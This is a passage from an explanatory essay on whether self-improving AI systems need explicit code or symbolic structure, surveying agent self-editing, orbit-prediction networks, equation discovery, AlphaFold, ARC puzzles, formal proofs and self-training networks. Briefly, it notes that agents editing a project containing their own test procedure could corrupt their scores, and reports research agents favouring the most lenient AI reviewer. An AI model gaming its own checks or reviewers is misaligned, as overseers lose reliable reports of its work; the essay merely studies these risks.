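The agents' code is explicit, but a neural network writes it, and much of the code works by sending instructions to a neural network. One way to compare the contributions of the code and the network is to replace the network while keeping the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with both the starting agent and the best evolved agents.

| Benchmark | Model doing the tasks | Starting code | Evolved code | Gain from new code |
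|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 points |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 points |

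On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the unedited agent's score by 17.8 points, slightly more than 80 iterations of self-editing had with o3-mini. With Claude, the self-edited agent scored only a little over a point higher than the unedited one. The edits may mainly have compensated for difficulties that o3-mini had with the starting tools but Claude did not.

SWE-bench gives the opposite result. Switching from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't improve the unedited agent at all, but the newer model did better with the evolved code than the model that had written it. A likely reason is that SWE-bench tasks can require careful changes to several existing files, which is awkward for an agent that can only overwrite whole files. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so better editing tools matter less. Poor tools can evidently limit what a model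 can do, and a better model can get more out of good tools. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the relative importance of tools and model could be different with the much stronger models of 2026.

Explicit code also does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with another. A reader can usually see what a new tool computes but not whether the model will use it well. Only the parts of the agent's code that run without the model have the advantages of explicit structure.

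The model also affects which edits the system tries. Ren and colleagues observe that earlier self-improving systems often had to search through assembly-like code or raw weights, whereas language models can search through more meaningful changes. Just as Lisp did for AM's mathematics, a language model makes a useful share of small revisions to agent code sensible enough to test. Lenat had to build that property into a language by hand, while a language model gets at least some of it from training on human code. This weakens the argument that everything depends on the choice of representation, since Python was not designed for agents that revise themselves.

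### When agents edit training code

The agents in these experiments changed their scaffolds but not their weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a later system could rewrite its own training script to update its model, but they left this out because training a large model takes too much computing power. A laboratory that had a model write its successor's training code would apply the same idea across generations of models. AlphaEvolve took a small step toward this by producing a faster matrix routine.

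Editing training code combines the two kinds of representation. The revision is explicit, and people can inspect each changed line, but its main effect is a new set of unreadable weights. A programmer might correctly predict that a change will make training faster or more stable and still have no idea which abilities the resulting model will gain or lose. A system that improved itself this way would be evidence that explicit code is useful, but the knowledge the trained model relies on could remain entirely in its weights.

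*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller version of this process that already exists, in which language-model agents improve optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. A small neural network controls each optimiser while it runs. A task agent edits the network's design, its training code and the optimiser, while a hyper agent edits the instructions for both agents. Each new version trains its network with the revised code and is then tested on a set of problems. After 100 rounds, the best versions outperformed existing human-designed optimisers on single-objective, constrained and multi-objective problems.

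The score measures how much of the possible improvement an optimiser achieves. If the optimiser starts at 100 and reaches 20, and the true minimum is 0, it scores 0.8. The test problem determines the true minimum, so the trained network can raise its score only by finding lower values. However, the agents work on a project that includes the testing procedure, so the score is independent of them only as long as their edits leave that procedure sound.

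The revisions improve the optimiser's network, while the language model that writes them stays the same, so Yu and colleagues can test many versions with little compute. Even so, they train each network for only five passes during the search, compared with 20 for the final version. The search could therefore favour a network that learns quickly but soon stops improving over one that would perform better after 20 passes. Laboratories would face this problem on a much larger scale with language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to try 80 changes to an agent's code, without training any model. If every candidate required a full training run, a laboratory could test very few, and it would have to judge most changes to the training code by their effect on smaller models or shorter runs.

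## What does automated scientific discovery show?

A laboratory that judges a change to its training code by small trial runs relies on indirect evidence, as scientists usually do. An automated discovery system revises a model of the world, such as an equation for planetary motion, and then must check whether the revision is right. If systems that write down laws discover more than systems that only predict, that supports the representation claim. If systems of either kind go wrong without an external test that could rule out their ideas, that supports the testing claim.

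Zenil and colleagues use science to support their argument. They think science can be reliable even though many conjectures are poor, because measurements, failed replications and contradictions can overturn them.

### Why data can fit the wrong cause

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of observations. In one model, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X nine times out of ten. In another, the coin sets Y, and X copies Y nine times out of ten. Both models predict that X and Y will both be 1 in 45% of observations, both be 0 in 45%, and differ in 10%, so further observation can't distinguish them. A preference for short programs doesn't help either, because swapping the letters X and Y turns one program into the other without changing its length.

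An intervention can distinguish the two models. Intervening on X means setting its value directly, overriding whatever normally determines it. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y is 1 when an experimenter sets X to 1. It can differ from P(Y = 1 | X = 1), the share of ordinary observations with X = 1 in which Y is also 1, which is 0.9 in both models. If X causes Y, then Y still copies X as before, so the probability under intervention is also 0.9. If Y causes X, the coin still determines Y, so the probability falls to 0.5.

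A third possibility is that a hidden variable Z causes both X and Y. If each copies Z about 94.7% of the time, they again agree in 90% of observations.

| Model | X and Y agree | Chance that Y is 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X is 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z causes both | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If an experimenter sets X to 1 in 20 trials, Y should equal 1 in about 18 of them under the first model and about 10 under the other two. A result near 10 would leave two models, and only an intervention on Y could distinguish them.

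A causal effect is identified when every model compatible with the data and the assumptions implies the same value for it. Here the observations alone do not identify the effect of X on Y. Assumptions can rule out some models. If X always happens before Y, then Y can't cause X, but a hidden common cause remains possible. Deciding X by a coin toss, as in a randomised trial, rules out both possibilities.

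The same problem arises in an agent's own records. Suppose the agent solves more of the tasks on which it uses its new debugging tool. The tool may have helped, or the agent may use it mainly on easy tasks. Running the agent on the same tasks with and without the tool would separate the two explanations.

None of this requires a symbolic system. A neural network that can choose X and then observe Y can learn the difference between the three models, but training a network only to predict pairs of observations provides no basis for preferring any of them.

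### What did a network learn from planetary orbits?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

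They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, and its squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised from a little new information by fine-tuning it separately on 100 small datasets. The answers in these datasets were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar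 ones.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a more specific test, of whether the network could predict gravitational force. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. When fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used PySR, a program that searches for equations, to find a formula that matched its predictions. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas did not include the distance.

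For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples. The task was therefore feasible for a learner given the right variables, but the network had to find them itself. The five strange formulas are weaker evidence that the network had learned five different laws, because a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions it has to match are bad.

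The force test also depends on each planet's mass, which no predictor could work out from the orbit. The mass affects the force on the planet but has almost no effect on its path, just as heavy and light objects fall together in a vacuum. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the simulated systems by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, and the network still did badly.

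A likely explanation is that predicting the next position doesn't require the force. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The networks had learned as much about the board as their original task needed.

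Language models that have read about Newton's law can also fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path with ten force values and asked them to fill in 440 more, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This was a small experiment with models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

### Can a different network find the force?

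Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear readout of the network's symbols recovered only 86% of the variation in position. The network needed accurate positions to work out the distance between two bodies.

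They therefore gave their own Transformer continuous coordinates. Small errors built up from step to step until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. To make the network more robust, they added noise to the past positions during training. It then predicted elliptical orbits well, but what it represented internally depended on how many past positions it was given. The table shows how accurately a linear readout could recover each kind of quantity, where 1 is perfect.

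| Positions the network sees | Shape of the ellipse | Force | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 | More accurate |
| Last 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 | Less accurate |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If r(t) is the position at time t, a(t) the acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The network can compute them from the two positions it sees, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, a method that is less sensitive to noise.

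This shows that an ordinary Transformer can represent forces. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more than two. If they had chosen the number by the network's accuracy, they would have picked 100, so a system that revised itself to predict these orbits better would have moved away from Newton's law. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which could not state the law itself. They suggest that a fully autonomous system would need an additional component to turn such internal quantities into equations.

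Another advantage of an explicit equation is that its quantities can be changed. If the sun's mass suddenly halved, anyone with Newton's law could halve the mass in the equation and work out that a planet on a circular orbit would escape along a parabola. Neither version of Liu and colleagues' network has a mass to change, because the sun was the same in all their training data. Training on suns of different masses might teach a network to handle such cases, but someone would first have to realise that the sun's mass is worth varying.

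### How programs search for laws

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of data. Like AlphaEvolve, a typical program uses evolutionary search. It evolves equations represented as trees of operations and adjusts their constants to fit the data. The resulting equation is an explicit generative structure, unlike the orbit network's weights.

Pat Langley and colleagues developed BACON, one of the earliest discovery programs, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It uses simple rules to look for quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law from planets' distances from the sun, D, and their orbital periods, P. With D in units of the earth's distance and P in years, three planets have the following values.

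| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two and finds that their product, D³/P², is constant. The search is short because people had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare.

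In 2020 the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark presented AI Feynman, software that uses a neural network to help find an equation that fits a set of data. It trains the network on the data, then tests whether the network's output has useful properties, such as depending only on the difference between two variables. In that case, it can replace the two variables with their difference and search for a shorter equation. AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. Although a neural network helps with the search, the result is an equation that anyone can check.

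AI-Newton, which researchers at Peking University presented in 2025, goes further by defining some of its own quantities. It starts with simulated mechanics experiments, introduces concepts that help explain them, and tries to extend laws from one experiment to others. From noisy data, it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Inventing useful concepts is closer to what the orbit network failed to do than fitting an equation to variables people have named. But people designed the experiments and already knew the laws, so rediscovering them doesn't show how well the method would work in an unfamiliar field.

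### Do language models discover equations or recall them?

A language model has probably read most of the equations in Feynman's lectures, so it may recall one from the names of the variables without learning anything from the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this. On problems based on these equations, a model's error dropped sharply within its first few attempts, which suggests recall more than gradual search.

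Their benchmark has 239 problems designed to make recall harder. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable, such as distance instead of force in Newton's law of gravitation. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include the familiar term −kA² and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration and k and β are constants.

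Shojaee and colleagues scored each system on numerical and symbolic accuracy. Numerical accuracy is the share of problems on which every test prediction is within 10% of the true value. Symbolic accuracy is the share on which the equation has the right form, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample. The table gives the best score on each measure, along with the numerical accuracy of a newer system described in *InsightSR* (2026).

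| Problems | Best numerical accuracy, 2025 | Best symbolic accuracy, 2025 | InsightSR, numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 50.5% | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Invented terms: chemistry | 66.7% | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Invented terms: biology | 58.3% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| Invented terms: physics | 36.4% | 9.9% | 40.9% |
| Invented terms: materials science | 88.3% | 28.1% | 92.0% |

A system can fit the data well without finding the underlying law. In materials science, the system with the best numerical accuracy found the correct form of the equation in only 20.2% of cases. Systems with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to predict better outside the range of their training data. This supports the view that the right explicit structure helps with new cases, but the study compared good equations with bad ones and did not include a neural network that predicted the values directly.

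InsightSR recovered 95% of the original Feynman equations exactly. Its large gain on the benchmark came on rearranged versions of these equations, where knowledge of the originals could help. On equations with invented terms, it was close to the best results of 2025, but in biology it was below them. *AutoSR* (2026) reports correct forms for all six of its rearranged equations, in 6 to 16 minutes each. These six were selected from the 111, so the result is not a success rate for the benchmark.

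Invented terms can also be less novel than they seem. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, point out that an unfamiliar equation may consist entirely of familiar parts, such as powers, exponentials and products. They built a simple search that doesn't use the variables' meanings. It adds up to five terms from a fixed list, each time choosing the one that most reduces the error. The list has 10 to 60 terms, depending on the number of variables. The next table uses a stricter definition of numerical accuracy, which requires more than 95% of the test predictions to be within 1% of the true values.

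| Method | Uses a language model | Numerical accuracy | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | No | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | Yes | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | Yes | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms | No | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Adding a language model's suggestions to the list hardly increased the number of solved problems. They helped substantially only after Yao and colleagues cut the list down to polynomials. A good vocabulary can therefore produce results that look like scientific insight, much as Lenat thought Lisp had done for AM. The 19.8% solve rate is somewhat generous, because it counts an equation with extra terms as correct if setting their constants to zero would give the true form. Even by that measure, four out of five problems remained unsolved, although the search usually found equations that predicted the data well.

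The newest of these results comes closest to self-revision. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) optimises the scaffold that a language model uses to search for equations, then freezes it before testing it on the problems with invented terms. With the small open model Qwen3-Coder, the optimised scaffold reached 12.7% symbolic accuracy, compared with 7.0% for SR-Scientist with the same model. With two other models, the gains over SR-Scientist were 1.6 and 4.4 points. Revising the search procedure evidently helps, but the best of these scores is lower than the 19.8% for the fixed list. That comparison needs caution because the two papers judge equations by different rules.

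### AlphaFold and prediction without a law

The most successful use of AI in science so far is AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, without producing an equation. In 2020 it clearly won CASP, a contest in which the organisers hold back newly measured structures until the predictions are in. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. A public database now contains more than 200 million predicted structures. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

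Another reason AlphaFold is a problem for the representation claim is that its developers used it to improve itself. They had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new network on its most confident predictions together with measured structures. The new network was more accurate, even though the revision changed only weights and used the model's own predictions and confidence estimates. The developers still used measured structures for training and tested the new network on others, as the testing claim would require.

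A defender of explicit structure can reply that people designed the whole procedure and built knowledge of protein geometry and evolution into the network. The task also stayed the same, and the network had many measured structures to learn from. The orbit network, too, did very well as long as it only had to predict orbits.

Scientists can use AlphaFold to correct a wrong guess about a protein's shape, interpret unclear laboratory data or choose which part of a protein to alter, but they can't use it in the same way to revise a theory of folding, because it doesn't describe the forces involved or the steps by which a protein reaches its shape. It may also predict almost the same shape for a protein with a mutation that stops it from folding. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, scientists won't find the failed assumption written in the network. Its developers can add data or change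 the design and retrain it, which may be enough for a system whose aim is better predictions.

### What happens when outsiders check whole projects?

Equation benchmarks and protein contests specify what a system must predict. A research project also involves choosing the hypotheses and deciding what would count as an answer. Some developers have tested systems on whole projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is an unreliable test. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a repeat review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

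Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a stricter test. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked original authors to review the results. One question was how language models' personas are structured and can be controlled, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access.

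The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original researchers', but they gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

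The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds, this internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool.

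This result complicates the testing claim but doesn't contradict it. The agents accepted experimental results that refuted their ideas, and one ran a comparison that overturned its paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat. But the agents lacked a good next idea after a rejection, and explicit structure didn't give them one, although they wrote their hypotheses, code and research logs in a form that anyone could inspect. The AI reviewers may also have been less perceptive than they seemed, because they judged only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

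Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces reach many different species because the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter. In early 2025 they asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, how the pieces reach so many species. Its top hypothesis matched their finding.

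The laboratory had finished its experiments before the system made its proposal, so the system could not have influenced the result. It is less clear how original the proposal was. The system had access to an earlier paper in which the same group had already reported that the shells take tails from viruses, so the remaining step was smaller than it first appeared. One match is also little evidence of how often such proposals are wrong. The hypothesis was stated in ordinary language, with no equation or program, but its mechanism was specific enough for a laboratory to test by giving a shell a different tail and observing which bacteria it enters.

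## Can neural networks do without explicit structure?

AlphaFold 2 became more accurate by training on its own predictions, and it never contained a written theory of folding. Researchers who doubt the representation claim see this as part of a pattern in the history of AI, in which systems with little built-in structure overtake carefully designed ones.

### The argument from computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods win in the long run if they can use more and more computation. In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, while most researchers had been trying to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision,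 networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

The argument depends on the falling price of computation. Suppose hand-built knowledge lets a program do a task with a tenth of the computation a general program needs, and the price of computation halves every two years. In less than seven years, the general program can run on ten times the computation for the same money. The hand-built program benefits from lower prices too, so it keeps its lead only if it can use extra computation equally well. Sutton thinks it usually can't, because built-in knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to scale up.

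Sutton argues against building in what people already know, not against explicit structure. He recommends search and learning, and search can use explicit structure, as when a chess program searches through moves under exact rules. He wants researchers to build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries. DreamCoder, which found its own route from filtering a list to sorting one, largely follows that advice. The fixed list of terms that Yao and colleagues used to find equations does not, and Sutton would expect its advantage to be temporary.

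Scientific American's 2025 article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes Sutton as standing by his argument and adding that "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". For much of AI's history, people did build symbolic systems by hand. Lenat started the largest of them, Cyc, in 1984, and it now holds more than 25 million statements, such as "a daughter is a child". But a language model can now write thousands of programs in an afternoon, so explicit structure no longer has to come from people.

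### The case for hybrid systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not enough and that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus makes a bolder case in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, based on the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One file of 3,167 lines consists largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus concludes that Claude Code succeeds because it combines older rule-based methods with newer neural ones, not because of scaling.

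The code shows that Anthropic uses conventional software where it wants predictable behaviour, but not how much of the agent's success comes from that software. To measure that, someone would have to run the same model with and without the software, and several models with the same software. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues swapped models and agent code in the Darwin Gödel Machine, new code helped more than a better model on one benchmark and less on the other. Marcus also counts AlphaFold as neurosymbolic, a definition so broad that it covers almost every useful AI system, including one that improved without producing any explicit theory.

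Scientific American describes a more specific benefit, which is that a system with symbolic structure can learn from fewer examples. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. She says a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth. This matters in fields such as robotics, where data are often scarce. The result is compatible with Sutton's view, since he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

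Many AI researchers favour a mixture of neural and symbolic techniques. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people and asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Only slightly more than 55% of participants answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8% said at least half, which is about 160 people, or a third of the full sample. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that, in the same survey, 76% thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

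These opinions predate the models of 2026, and the questions were about reasoning, not self-revision. It is also unclear what respondents meant by symbolic techniques. Only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. Some of the others might have considered a language model that runs a short Python program symbolic enough.

### Writing a rule or predicting the answer

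The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, allow a closer comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. A system can do this by induction, writing a program that reproduces the examples and then running it on the new grid, or by transduction, predicting the output grid directly.

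Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one model for induction and another for transduction, using the same kind of network and the same training puzzles. The models solved different puzzles, so at the time neither method could replace the other. Induction did better when a puzzle required exact computation or combined several concepts, and transduction did better with less precise visual patterns. Together, the models approached average human performance.

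The system could also run each candidate program on the example pairs and discard it if it failed, an advantage that had little to do with representation. It had no such check for a grid predicted directly. Induction therefore combined an explicit rule with a test, so its successes support the representation claim and the testing claim equally.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) then presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that predicts answers directly. It starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. In each cycle, the network updates a set of internal numbers using the puzzle and the current guess, then uses those numbers to update the guess. It scored about 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, without writing a program. However, it revises its answers but does not revise itself. Its training data also included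 the example pairs from the test puzzles, so it had practised on the rules it would need.

In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Berman did well on ARC by having a language model evolve Python programs. In 2025 he had a newer model evolve English instructions instead, which fall between a program and a direct prediction. He reported 79.6% on the original puzzles and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. He thought many of the rules were easier to express in English than in code. Because he also changed the model, it's hard to say how much switching to English contributed, but explicit instructions evidently don't have to be executable to be useful.

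The original puzzles no longer separate the best systems. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports a score of 97.5%. The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive environments without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

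The 37-point difference comes from ordinary code around the model, which fits Marcus's view that such code matters. But a harness that manages context helps the model keep track of what has happened, which is different from giving it a representation of the rules. We also can't tell from the scores how Astra worked out the rules. It could have written and run a simulation of each environment, described the rules to itself in words, or relied on patterns in its weights.

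Leading systems can write and run code, and coding agents do so constantly. Zenil and colleagues go further, describing Astra and Anthropic's Fable as neurosymbolic systems that "are no longer purely statistical LLMs". If that is right, the success of these systems doesn't count against the representation claim. But Zenil and colleagues didn't include Astra or Fable among the 26 models they measured, so their experiments can't support this description.

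### Do formal proofs help to find results or to check them?

Mathematics allows another comparison, because a system can write the same argument in ordinary or formal language. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three of the four by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the slowest solutions took three days.

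AlphaProof also updated its own weights during the competition. It generated variations on a problem, tried to prove them and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, until it could solve the original. The formal language helped with discovery as well as checking, because training on accepted proofs made the network better at finding new ones.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits, and human experts graded their proofs. So a system can find proofs at this level without writing in a formal language. The company Harmonic also reported a gold-level result that year, with proofs written in the formal language Lean. Because the systems differed in their models, training and computing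 power, these results don't show whether ordinary or formal language makes discovery easier.

Checking becomes harder as the number of results grows. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 28 years.

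A Lean proof doesn't show how the model found the result, since the model may have worked out the argument in ordinary language and formalised it afterwards. Formal proofs are much more clearly useful for checking. A system that trains on its own results needs some way to reject the wrong ones, and a proof checker can do this thousands of times a day. This supports the testing claim, but it supports the representation claim only where reliable checking requires a formal statement, as it does with Lean but not with a laboratory measurement.

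### Networks that train themselves

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a method developed by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, comes close to testing whether networks can revise themselves without explicit structure. For each new passage of text, the model writes several sets of training examples, mostly statements that follow from the passage. Each set trains a separate temporary copy of the model. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it, and the original model learns to write the kind of examples that produced the best copy.

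On questions about a set of passages, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.7% before studying the passages and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Training on examples it wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%, and learning to write better examples raised it to 47.0%. This was slightly higher than the 46.3% it reached with examples from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a separate experiment with simplified ARC puzzles, a smaller model chose how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test included only eight puzzles.

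The training examples in the first experiment are ordinary sentences, not executable code, and the lasting change is in the weights. People supply the questions and their correct answers. SEAL therefore has an independent test and very little explicit structure, so its improvement is evidence against the representation claim. This evidence is limited because the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it absorbed new ones, so its revisions were not yet reliable in the long run.

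*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes a system that starts from a trained language model and needs no further human examples. The model invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them. In some it predicts a program's output, in others it finds an input that produces a given output, and in the rest it writes a program to match several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check each answer.

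The model also receives a reward for inventing tasks of suitable difficulty. If it succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts at a task, the reward is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a task it solves in two of eight attempts, and zero for one it always solves. This encourages the model to invent tasks it can solve only occasionally.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. It gained 5.0 points on coding and 15.2 on mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Whatever it learned was general enough to help with mathematics too, and is now stored in the weights, where nobody can read it as a set of rules.

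| System | What the model produces | What judges the revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, text passages | Statements to train on | Questions with known answers | 32.7% to 47.0% |
| SEAL, ARC puzzles | Transformed examples and training settings | Known solutions | 20% to 72.5% |
| Absolute Zero | Programming tasks and solutions | A program run | 40.2% to 50.4% |

Absolute Zero is harder to classify than SEAL. A sceptic would emphasise that the part that improves is a neural network. But every task is an explicit program, which the interpreter needs in order to judge the answers. The experiment shows that a network can develop a more general skill by practising with explicit structures, but not that it could have learned the skill without them.

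*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL by letting the model write its own instructions for producing training examples. When given a record of earlier instructions and their scores, the model wrote instructions that came close to the best human-written ones in performance but did not surpass them. Its instructions also became increasingly similar. More freedom to revise the process did not yet produce a better one, even though results were still tested independently against known answers.

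A revision that isn't understood can still be safe to try if the system can undo it. Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which let a system modify its own behaviour and undid the modifications that did not lead to faster long-term gains in reward. Such a system needs a record of its changes and a trustworthy measure of reward, but it can discard a harmful change without an explanation of why it was harmful.

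### Can a network revise one part of what it knows?

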